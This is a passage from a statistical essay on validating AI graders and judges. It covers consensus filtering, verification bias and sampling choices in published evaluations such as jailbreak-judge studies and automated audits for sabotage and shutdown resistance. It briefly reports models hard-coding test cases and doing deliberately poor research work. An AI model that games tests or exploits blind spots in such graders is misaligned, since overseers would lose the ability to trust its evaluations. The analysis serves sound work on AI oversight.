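On HCA, a random judge scores about 0, and a judge that agrees with people as much as they agree with one another scores 1. Disputed items make up half of the ratings of why a change was made but carry only 17% of the weight, and depending on the set, 4% to 34% of all items carry none. HCA is therefore a gradual form of consensus filtering. He et al. recommend publishing it with the results for each level of consensus, and it would be misleading without them.

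### Whether disputed items have a right answer

The case for dropping disputed items is that a grader can't be wrong if there is no right answer. When careful readers split evenly over a transcript, the majority label may depend on who happened to be on the panel. Counting a mismatch as the grader's error adds noise to the validation and makes a good grader look worse than it is. If two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, an excellent grader and a coin flip will each match one of them, so the item can't be used to distinguish them.

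There is good reason not to score disputed items against a single label, but that doesn't justify ignoring them, because the grader will still give verdicts on them in use, and those verdicts will count towards the reported failure rate. Suppose readers agree that 5% of transcripts are bad and 80% are fine, and disagree about the other 15%. Two graders match the readers on every undisputed transcript, but the first flags all the disputed ones as bad and the second flags none. Consensus filtering removes the disputed transcripts, so both graders score 100% agreement. On the full set, the reported failure rate is 20% with the first grader and 5% with the second.

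Many disputed items also have a right answer, even if the first reading didn't settle it. One reader may have missed a line in a long transcript, which a second look would fix. Others may have applied different standards because the instructions were vague. When Weng and colleagues switched judges from a strict safety policy to a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A record whose verdict depends on the policy has a right answer once the developer states which policy applies.

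Some items have more than one acceptable answer even for a single reader. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual instruction to pick one label hides this. They would let raters choose every label that could reasonably apply, and they call these labels a response set. The person using the grader can then decide how to treat the unclear cases. For example, a content filter might block anything toxic on any reasonable reading.

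When raters must choose one label, their votes don't show how many of them would also have accepted another. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 40% call it harmless. Each rater may consider only one label acceptable. Or 20% may accept only "toxic", while the other 80% accept both labels and choose between them at random. Both cases produce the same votes, but 60% of raters would accept "toxic" in the first case and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets of labels raters find acceptable can be recovered from forced choices only if raters are told what to do when several labels fit.

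One study tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced-choice labels. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. On another task, about the fluency of summaries, the judge chosen using a forced-choice measure misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did.

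The human response sets in these experiments were partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried a range of probabilities. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as their own until that probability reached about 0.2 or 0.3. The 30% figure shows how badly a choice of judge can go wrong, but the loss won't necessarily be that large on every task.

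Their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact size. The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option for single answers, or "tie" for comparisons, and tell raters when to use it. If that isn't possible, raters can give response sets, though this takes more effort. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small subset. In the experiments, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If only forced choices exist, comparing the spread of the judge's answers with the spread of people's answers is better than scoring the judge against the majority.

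These options also leave unclear cases for people to decide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to give a verdict on a borderline case leaves it to make a value judgement that the written rules left open, while the result looks as if it followed from the rules. If the validation excluded such cases, nobody would be checking how the model makes those judgements.

A developer can still report agreement on undisputed items, as long as the report also gives the share of items in dispute and how often the grader flags them. For the two graders with 100% agreement, the report would show that 15% of items are in dispute, and that one grader flags all of these items while the other flags none. This is enough to explain the 15-point difference in their failure rates.

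## Samples that make a grader look worse

Uneven sampling can also make a grader look worse. When a developer uses the grader's verdicts to choose which items humans label, percent agreement usually falls, kappa can rise or fall, and sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions.

### Equal numbers of flags and passes

Suppose the grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 grades 10,000 transcripts, of which 5% are bad. It flags 1,400 of them (450 bad and 950 good) and passes 8,600, including 50 bad ones. The developer then has people label a random 700 of the flagged transcripts and a random 700 of the passed ones. On average, they confirm 225 of the flags and find about 4 bad transcripts among the passes.

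| | All 10,000 transcripts | 700 flags and 700 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 66% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sample contains half of the flags but only 8% of the passes. False alarms therefore make up 34% of the sample, compared with 9.5% of the population, which lowers both agreement and specificity. Sensitivity rises because the sample includes half of the bad transcripts that the grader caught and very few of those it missed. A developer who trusted the table's right-hand column would expect the grader to miss one bad transcript in 50, but it misses one in ten.

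Kappa follows a simple rule in such a sample. Half of the items are flags, so chance agreement is one half, whatever share of the items people call bad. Observed agreement is the average of precision and negative predictive value (NPV). Kappa is then

κ = ((precision + NPV) / 2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = precision + NPV − 1,

which here is 0.321 + 0.994 − 1 = 0.32.

To see when this lies above the population kappa, write K for precision + NPV − 1, π for the prevalence and q for the share of the population that the grader flags. The population kappa equals

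2q(1 − q)K / (π(1 − q) + q(1 − π)).

Suppose a grader does better than chance and flags a share q of all items, while people flag a share π. K, the kappa on a sample balanced by the grader's verdicts, is higher than the kappa on all items when (π − q)(1 − 2q) is positive. So if the grader flags fewer than half of all items, balancing raises kappa when the grader flags less often than people do and lowers it when the grader flags more often.

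The same algebra shows that balancing by the human label has the opposite effect, as long as both π and q are below one half. The table compares the 0.90 grader with a more cautious one (sensitivity 0.61, specificity 0.99) from the discussion of kappa, again at 5% prevalence.

| | 0.90 grader | Cautious grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transcripts flagged | 14% | 4% |
| Kappa, random sample | 0.43 | 0.66 |
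| Kappa, balanced by human label | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kappa, balanced by grader verdict | 0.32 | 0.74 |

When a sample is balanced by the cautious grader's verdicts instead of drawn at random, kappa rises but percent agreement falls from 97% to 87%. Agreement falls because the grader's flags are right less often than its passes, and the balanced sample has a larger share of flags.

Cautious graders occur in practice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could find faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark of sentence pairs. A panel of models flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although human judges considered 5.5% faulty. The panel agreed with held-out human judges on 94.9% of pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones. The published figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.15 on the whole benchmark and 0.25 on a sample with equal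 numbers of flags and passes. When models rated the sentences instead of choosing between them, they missed fewer faulty pairs but wrongly flagged between 5.4% and 23.2% of the clearly good ones. Changing the question put to a grader can therefore change whether this kind of sampling raises or lowers its kappa.

### Verification bias

Doctors often have the same problem, because they tend to order an expensive or invasive confirmatory test only for patients whose first test was positive. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that sampling separately by test result gives valid predictive values but not valid sensitivity or specificity.

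One of their examples is a study of 1,366 children who had their appendix removed. Of those with appendicitis, 96% had pain in the lower right of the abdomen, but so did 95% of those without it, which makes the pain look useless as a sign of the disease. But surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the children in whom its absence would have correctly ruled out appendicitis.

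Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It combines the predictive values from the labelled sample with the share of positive results in the whole population:

sensitivity = q × precision / (q × precision + (1 − q)(1 − NPV))

specificity = (1 − q) × NPV / ((1 − q) × NPV + q(1 − precision)).

For the 0.90 grader, q is 0.14. The caught share is 0.14 × 0.321 = 0.045 of all transcripts and the missed share is 0.86 × 0.006 = 0.005, so sensitivity is 0.90. With the second formula, the specificity estimate returns from 0.59 to 0.90. In this simple case the correction is equivalent to sampling weights, since each labelled flag stands for 2 transcripts and each labelled pass for about 12.

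*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) applies the correction to a study of heart scans for 487 patients with chest pain. Only 78 had the definitive test, made up of 62.5% of the patients with a positive scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The correction lowers sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0% and raises specificity from 65.0% to 94.4%.

It also implies that about 218 of the 407 patients with a negative scan had diseased arteries, because doctors checked 28 of them and found disease in 15. That estimate is right only if those 28 were typical of patients with negative scans. If doctors had picked the ones who worried them most, the true sensitivity would be higher than 24%.

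The correction assumes that whether someone checks an item depends only on the test result and not on anything else connected with the truth. A developer who has people read the passes that look suspicious will find too many misses and underestimate the grader's sensitivity. Picking short, simple passes would probably have the opposite effect. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) repeats the advice to verify a random share of the negatives.

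Their own data show how hard this can be. They compared three screening tests for prostate cancer in 403 men and offered a biopsy to anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because a computer system had detected something on his scan. Any estimate for the other 220 has to come from him or from a statistical model. A developer who labels only the transcripts that at least one of several graders flagged will know just as little about the transcripts that all the graders passed.

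Even with a random sample of passes, the corrected sensitivity can be very imprecise. The 0.90 grader's sample contains about 4 misses on average, but it could easily contain 1 or 8 by chance. With 225 confirmed flags, one miss would give a corrected sensitivity of 0.97, and eight would give 0.82.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients in which 40 of the 400 with normal results have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if 5 of the 40 turn out to have the disease, 77% if 2 do, 87% if 1 does, and 100% if none do. The paper also describes a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

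In simulations of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the confirmatory test, the corrected estimates were about right on average. But they were no more precise than estimates from a study of about 100 people who all had the test. The number of labels is therefore a poor guide to precision if nearly all of them are on flagged items.

If nobody labels any passes, the correction cannot be calculated. Suppose people had labelled all 1,400 of the grader's flags and nothing else. They would have confirmed 450, but the 8,600 passes could contain anywhere from 0 to 8,600 bad transcripts, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. High precision doesn't narrow this down. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 81.7% when looking for errors in reasoning but found only 62.5% of them.

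### Judges that scored near chance on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is the largest recent example of labelling only flagged outputs. It concludes that language-model judges are only slightly better than a coin flip at assessing whether an attack has made a model produce harmful content, although earlier validations had reported high agreement with humans.

The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open-weight models. They used five methods, ranging from repeating the request to automated searches for wording that gets past a model's refusals. A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output, and people labelled only outputs that it had scored as harmful. They rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments,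 the researchers agreed with the labellers' harmful-or-harmless verdict 95% of the time.

They left out the other outputs because of cost. Most attempts fail, and one method makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Labelling the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed would have used up the budget on refusals that the judge and the human both label harmless.

The paper reports a sample of 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), and describes it as relatively balanced. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642. The counts also fit the paper's statement that outputs become rarer as the human rating rises from 1 to 5. People therefore rejected almost four out of five of the flags they checked.

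This design works well for estimating StrongREJECT's precision, which is about 22% across the whole sample. That average depends on how many outputs the researchers labelled from each attack and model, so separate figures for each combination are more useful. For any other judge, the labels can measure precision only on outputs that StrongREJECT also flagged.

Low precision matters because researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its outputs. The more outputs an attack generates, the more chances it has to trigger a false alarm. The paper multiplies reported success rates by the judge's precision to correct for this. In one comparison, the correction moved an attack that used a very large number of attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest.

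The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs that the judge missed. For the 0.90 grader, multiplying the 14% flag rate by the precision of 0.32 gives 4.5%, slightly below the true 5%. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request. At 22% precision, the chance that at least one of ten flagged outputs is harmful would be 92% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a request that causes one false alarm is likely to cause more, so the real chance would be lower.

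The researchers balanced the main test sample between harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of attack and model, leaving 2,746 outputs. They tested four other judges on it: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On outputs from one model, JailJudge's area under the curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

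These figures can't be the judges' accuracy over all outputs. The paper doesn't make this argument, but it follows from how the researchers built the sample. StrongREJECT had flagged every item in the balanced set, so its sensitivity there would be 100%, its specificity 0% and its accuracy exactly 50%, however well it had done on the full set of outputs. Any judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would also score 50%, much as abdominal pain looked useless among children who had all had surgery.

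An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two accuracies can be. Suppose a first judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Of these, 220 are harmful, as are 90 of the 9,000 it passes. Among the flagged outputs, a second judge catches 60% of the harmful ones and passes 50% of the harmless ones. Among the outputs the first judge passed, which are mostly plain refusals, the second judge catches 20% of the harmful ones and passes 99% of the harmless ones.

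| Second judge | First judge's flags, balanced | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 94% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 48% |
| Specificity | 50% | 95% |

The 94% is no better as a summary, since a judge that passed everything would score 97% and only 24% of this judge's flags are right. Both columns are accurate. The left column shows that this judge is nearly useless for checking the first judge's flags, and the right shows that it handles ordinary refusals well.

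The filter also restricts the range of scores, because it removes most outputs that any reasonable judge would score near the bottom. This probably contributes to the weak correlations the paper found between judge scores and human ratings. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that filtering probably increased the share of non-refusals, which would explain why harmfulness was already fairly high at the start of the attacks.

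The study is still worrying for anyone who uses one judge to check another's flags, because its four judges could barely separate real successes from false alarms, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. All four are specialised safety models from 2024, though, so the result may not apply to a current general-purpose model with a detailed grading prompt.

The cost of labelling justifies labelling only a few passes, but not skipping them entirely. Adding 300 random passes would have increased the labelling work by less than 5%. If the labellers had found nothing harmful among them, they could have been 95% confident that less than about 1% of all passes were harmful. In the invented example, that bound would put the first judge's sensitivity at 71% or more, whereas labels on flags alone can't rule out a sensitivity close to zero.

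The researchers also used their labels to build two new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest keeps 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges was right, so the judges' average accuracy on it can't exceed 25%. Neither figure measures the judges' accuracy on a new attack.

JudgeStressTest contains evidence that the judges make the same mistakes. The researchers held out one judge at a time and looked at outputs that the other three had all got wrong. The held-out judges did much worse on these than on the full balanced set, with accuracies as low as 17%.

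### Benchmarks of deliberately hard pairs

Some benchmarks deliberately include only hard items. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with difficult questions with known answers in academic subjects, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 test items pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and the judge must pick the right one. The idea is that a model that can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to recognise the correct answer.

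With one common prompt, GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge on JudgeBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but their scoring rule is strict. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right both times on only 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. If an easier test doesn't use this rule, some of the gap between its scores and those on JudgeBench may therefore come from the scoring.

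Newer models do far better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with extended reasoning. These figures average accuracy over the two orders, so random guessing would score 50%. Under the original rule, Opus 5.5 would score at least 89%, because it could have made mistakes on at most about 11% of pairs.

Subramanian tested the same judges on other benchmarks, and the order of difficulty changed with the judge.

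| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

JudgeBench is the hardest of the three for Haiku 5.5 and the easiest for Opus 5.5. Its pairs were hard for GPT-4o in 2024, but that doesn't make them hard for every judge.

A low score on JudgeBench mostly means that the judge can't work out the right answer. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 54.6% when it solved the questions itself and 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores were almost identical. Subramanian tested small, fast models that give a verdict without written reasoning. The score of one of them, Jev 1.14, rose from 82.3% to 91.4% when it could compare each response with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6.

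GPT-4o's JudgeBench score is a poor measure of how often it would be wrong in ordinary use. If one pair in ten were as hard for it as those in JudgeBench, and it got 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be about 91%. A high or low score is also weak evidence of whether a judge would notice deception or sabotage in a transcript, since that may not require solving a difficult problem.

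Hard items are more useful for comparing judges because easy ones leave little room for differences. The best models scored up to 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, while scores on JudgeBench ranged from 33% to 81% across the models in the original study. But the choice of items can favour one judge over another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by about 8 points on pairs that were hard for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues then built a second set from Claude's answers, using pairs that were hard for Claude, and its accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o scored 53.9%.

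A developer can compare two graders without this bias by labelling a random sample of the transcripts on which they disagree. If the verdicts are pass or flag, exactly one grader is right on each of these transcripts, so their accuracies on the sample average 50% however good the graders are. The difference between those accuracies can still be used to calculate how much more accurate one grader is over all transcripts. If they disagree on 4% of all transcripts and the first is right on 70% of those, the first is 0.04 × (0.70 − 0.30), or 1.6 percentage points, more accurate overall. We can't tell from these labels whether the overall accuracies are 98% and 96.4% or 70% and 68.4%.

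## How published evaluations have validated their graders

None of the evaluations described here reports testing its grader only on clear cases. In most of them, researchers spread the human labels evenly across the grader's scores or across the kinds of prompt and behaviour in the test. This can still raise an agreement figure, but many publications leave out the details needed to tell whether it did.

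### Bloom's 40 transcripts

Bloom builds a whole evaluation, including the scenarios and any simulated tools, from a short description of a behaviour. In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models and four behaviours, including sabotage and resistance to shutdown. Claude Opus 4.1 graded every model on every behaviour.

To check the grader, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models (12 according to an appendix). They had settled the grader's instructions beforehand, so they didn't tune them to fit these labels. Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

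According to the post's appendix, the researchers selected transcripts "from across the behavior presence score spectrum", covering 12 behaviours and a variety of models and conversation lengths. The post doesn't give the number of transcripts at each score.

A correlation from 40 items is imprecise. A rough 95% interval comes from converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting back. For a Spearman correlation, the standard error of z is about √((1 + r²/2) / (n − 3)). With r = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.19, which gives an interval from 0.72 to 0.93. For Sonnet 4.5, the interval is from 0.54 to 0.87. The intervals overlap, but both graders scored the same transcripts, so comparing their errors directly could still show a real difference.

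The 0.86 is also the best of 11 results, and the best of several noisy results is usually partly luck. Gupta and colleagues say the two Claude models also did well because the team had refined the prompts by studying those models' mistakes. That advantage is fair as long as the same model and prompts are used for grading in practice.

The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, an average of three or four each. That is too few to check the grader on any single behaviour, and differences between the behaviours' average scores may have raised the pooled correlation. The post also gives no figure for agreement between two people, so readers can't tell how much room for improvement 0.86 leaves.

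In a separate test, several AI judges scored each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied much more. A Claude grader's verdicts near the threshold are therefore unlikely to change between runs, though they may still be wrong.

### Whether agreement at the extremes is enough

Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the lowest and highest score ranges. Gupta and colleagues consider this more important than agreement over the whole scale, because they often use a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. Spelled out, their argument is:

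1. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.
2. A grading error changes that share only if it moves a transcript across the threshold.
3. The grader agrees with people at the two ends of the scale.
4. Nearly all transcripts lie near one of the ends.
5. The reported share is therefore about right.

The post doesn't state that nearly all transcripts lie near the ends, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

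Suppose human scores scatter around the grader's with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The table shows how often a person would then put a transcript on the other side of the threshold from the grader. It also includes two invented populations, and the grader flags 21% of transcripts in each.

| Grader's score | Human falls on the other side | Polarised population | Spread-out population |
|---|---|---|---|
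| 1–2 | 0.1% | 76% | 35% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| 5 | 16% | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% | 10% |
| 7 | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| 8 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| 9 | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 2% |

The grader and a person would give different verdicts on about 2% of transcripts in the polarised population and 11% in the spread-out one. In the spread-out population, more than 90% of those disagreements are on transcripts the grader scored between 5 and 8.

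Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the reported rate, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the grader scored every transcript one point too high, people would flag 20% of the polarised population and only 12% of the spread-out one. The same grader error nearly doubles the reported rate in the spread-out population.

The argument works for a polarised population. A developer can show that its population is polarised by publishing the distribution of scores, or just the rates at two other thresholds. In the polarised population, 23% of transcripts score at least 5 and 18% score at least 9, so moving the threshold hardly changes the rate. In the spread-out population, 43% score at least 5 and 6% score at least 9.

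The Bloom post contains only hints about which case is more realistic. One is a model-written summary of a test on a deliberately altered model, in which 60% of transcripts scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. The remaining 16% scored 4 to 6, unless some scored 10. If people would have raised a quarter of that 16% to 7 or more, the share scoring 7 or more would have been 28% instead of 24%. The summary doesn't separate the 7s and 8s from the 9s.

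Another result points towards polarisation. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most from run to run in scenarios with middling averages. An average of 5 can come from five transcripts that all score 5, with no variation, or from a mixture of 1s and 9s. High variation suggests that at least some middling averages include transcripts that were individually clear, though it doesn't show how many.

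The post groups the scores into bands of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, so the top band begins exactly at the threshold. Agreement in that band is therefore a form of precision and bears directly on the reported rate. But most of the grader's misses would come from the middle band, where agreement was less consistent. If the 40 transcripts were spread evenly over the ten scores, the middle band would hold about 12 of them. If people agreed with the grader on 8 of those 12, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%.

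Even good agreement in the top band may not hold in the population if the sample contains as many 10s as 7s but the population contains mostly 7s. The argument also doesn't help when the reported Bloom result is the average score, as it is in some experiments, because errors anywhere on the scale affect the average.

### The test on ten altered models

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could tell altered models from ordinary ones. They wrote ten system prompts, each instructing a Claude model to show one odd trait, such as flattery, defending inanimate objects or becoming steadily more peppy. For each trait they generated 50 transcripts with the altered model and 50 with the original, and repeated this three times. They hid the relevant part of the system prompt from the grader.

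Bloom clearly separated the original model from the altered one for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the original model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect.

If a grader reports a trait more often in a model altered to show it than in the original model, that is useful evidence that the whole system responds to real changes in behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that the grader is accurate, because even a poor grader can separate two groups that differ a lot. Suppose the altered model shows the trait in 80% of transcripts and the original in 10%. A grader that catches 60% of the transcripts with the trait and wrongly flags 20% of those without it would report rates of 52% and 24%. With 50 transcripts from each model, that difference is about three standard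 errors, so the test would count as a success. The same grader would report a rate of about 20% for a model that shows the trait in only 1% of transcripts.

Medical studies that compare known patients with healthy controls have a similar weakness. Bloom's contrast was probably less extreme than in many of those studies, since some of the original models already showed the trait fairly often. According to the model-written summaries, 42% of one original model's scores for hard-coding test cases (writing code that passes the tests without solving the task) were high, as were 14% of another's scores for deliberately poor research work.

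The size of the gap between two versions of a model also depends on parts of Bloom other than the grader. When the researchers kept the scenarios and the grader fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversation, the gap for the peppiness trait was about one point with GPT-5 and about six points with the other models. The gap may therefore be small because the conversations failed to draw out the trait, or large because they made it very obvious.

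### Petri and Anthropic's model assessments

Bloom measures one behaviour at a time. In Petri, a related Anthropic tool released in October 2025, an automated auditor puts the tested model through a wide range of scenarios, and graders score each transcript on many dimensions. According to Anthropic, the graders then "surface the most concerning transcripts for human review".

Reading the highest-scoring transcripts is a sensible way to find problems, since a person soon notices false alarms. But it gives people little chance to notice bad transcripts that scored low. Labelling only the transcripts a grader flags has the same limitation, and agreement on the highest-scoring transcripts doesn't establish agreement on all of them.

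Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as graders. Each tested model received 1,086 scores, one for each combination of 181 scenarios, two auditors and three graders. Using graders from different companies makes it less likely that one model's quirks decide the result. Neither announcement gives a figure for agreement with human labels, though the first refers readers to a technical report for its methods.

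Anthropic presents the scores mainly as a way to compare models, both in the 2026 announcement and in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. For example, it calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. If a grader is equally harsh on every model, the ranking won't change. The comparison is less reliable if the grader misreads one model's style more often than another's, and validating the grader on a mixture of models may not reveal this difference.

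Anthropic's experts also read some of the transcripts, which can reveal errors that agreement figures don't. With Petri 2.0, for example, several models appeared to take less unprompted initiative after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave because these were less prominent in the new scenarios.

### Spreading the labels over the grader's scores

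In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe their sampling in more detail than most papers do. In their benchmark, models search for formulas that fit scientific data. One grader checks each formula against a list of scientific requirements, another compares it with a hidden formula, and a third decides whether the model has reproduced a published formula from memory.

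For each grader, the researchers took 15 items from each of nine models, 135 in all, and spread them as evenly as they could across the grader's output levels. Five experts labelled every item without seeing the grader's answer or the model's name. The even spread let the researchers check every level with similar precision and kept one common label from dominating the result. The researchers state that the figures measure reliability on this sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's natural output.

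| Grader | Exact agreement | Kappa with expert majority | Average kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific requirements | 92% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Match to hidden formula | 67% | 0.84 (weighted) | 0.84 (weighted) |
| Recall from memory | 89% | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Readers can roughly estimate how the even spread affected the memory grader's kappa. The grader had called half of the sampled items matches, so kappa equals precision plus negative predictive value minus one. Across the benchmark, models reproduced the published formula in 31.7% of cases. Each case combines five verdicts, so this figure only approximates the share of single verdicts that were positive. If the grader's positive and negative verdicts were equally accurate, a kappa of 0.77 on the sample would correspond to about 0.74 on the whole benchmark. It would be 0.82 if all the errors were false matches and 0.68 if they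 were all missed matches. The even spread may therefore have raised or lowered kappa, by less than 0.1 either way.

The grader that compares formulas uses five levels, four of which commonly occur. Its weighted kappa, like a correlation, rises when the scores are more spread out. The grader matched the experts exactly on two thirds of items and was within one level on 98.5%. If 70% of formulas in the full benchmark fell in the middle two of the four common levels and 15% in each outer one, weighted kappa would be about 0.78 instead of 0.84, even with disagreements of the same size.

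Huang and colleagues tested the grader that checks scientific requirements on 892 human-labelled checks from only 135 formulas. Errors on the same formula may be related, so they rightly resampled whole formulas when they calculated the confidence interval. The grader's kappa of 0.82 is at the bottom of the range for pairs of experts, 0.82 to 0.91. The grader also had an easier target, because the researchers compared it with the majority of five experts but compared the experts only with one another.

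### Equal numbers from each kind of prompt

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. Each of its 270 scenarios has five versions. Four ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and one is harmless. Three people labeled 1,000 of the 21,600 responses, 200 for each version. The five versions are also equally common in the full benchmark, so the sample had the same mix of versions and the researchers didn't need to reweight it.

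GPT-5.5, the main grader, agreed with the human majority on 90.8% of responses, with a reported kappa of 0.857. Agreement varied considerably between the versions.

| Version of the request | Grader matches human majority | Kappa | All three humans agree | Two graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.62 | 79.5% | 96.3% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.86 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.2% | 92.4% |
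| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.91 | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Harmless | 99.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The pooled kappa of 0.857 overstates how well the grader recognises refusals. With 90.8% agreement, it implies chance agreement of (0.908 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857), or 0.36, but two labels that both raters use at similar rates would give at least 0.5. The researchers seem to have counted four labels, compliance and refusal for the misconduct requests and another pair for the harmless ones. Human and grader could never confuse the two pairs, because both knew which kind of request they were looking at, yet a four-label kappa counts keeping them apart as agreement beyond chance.

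On the four misconduct versions alone, the grader agreed with people on 88.7% of responses. Models refused about half of those requests in the benchmark, so chance agreement is about 0.5 and kappa is roughly 0.77.

Agreement was not lowest on the most heavily disguised requests. Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote the "most overt" and "covert" versions by hand, often as questions about whether or how to do something. A model then rewrote them as "overt" and "most covert" requests for a specific piece of work, such as a results table or a referee report. A grader can probably tell more easily whether a response contains the requested table than whether general advice amounts to help with misconduct. The paper's main finding, that models failed to refuse 71.7% of the most covert requests, therefore comes from a version on which the grader did very well. The 45.4% refusal rate for covert requests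 is less certain.

The covert version also shows why agreement between two graders is a poor substitute for human labels. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 92.4% of responses to covert requests, but each matched the human majority on only about 77% of the responses that people had labelled. The two models must often have made the same mistakes, or at least shared a reading that differed from the human majority's.

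### Two samples from the same evaluation

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for social behaviour such as flattery, claims to have feelings and attempts to prolong a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 was the grader. In a first study, two people labelled each of 90 responses, but the researchers don't explain in their description of the study how they chose the responses. The grader agreed with individual labellers 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of labellers agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

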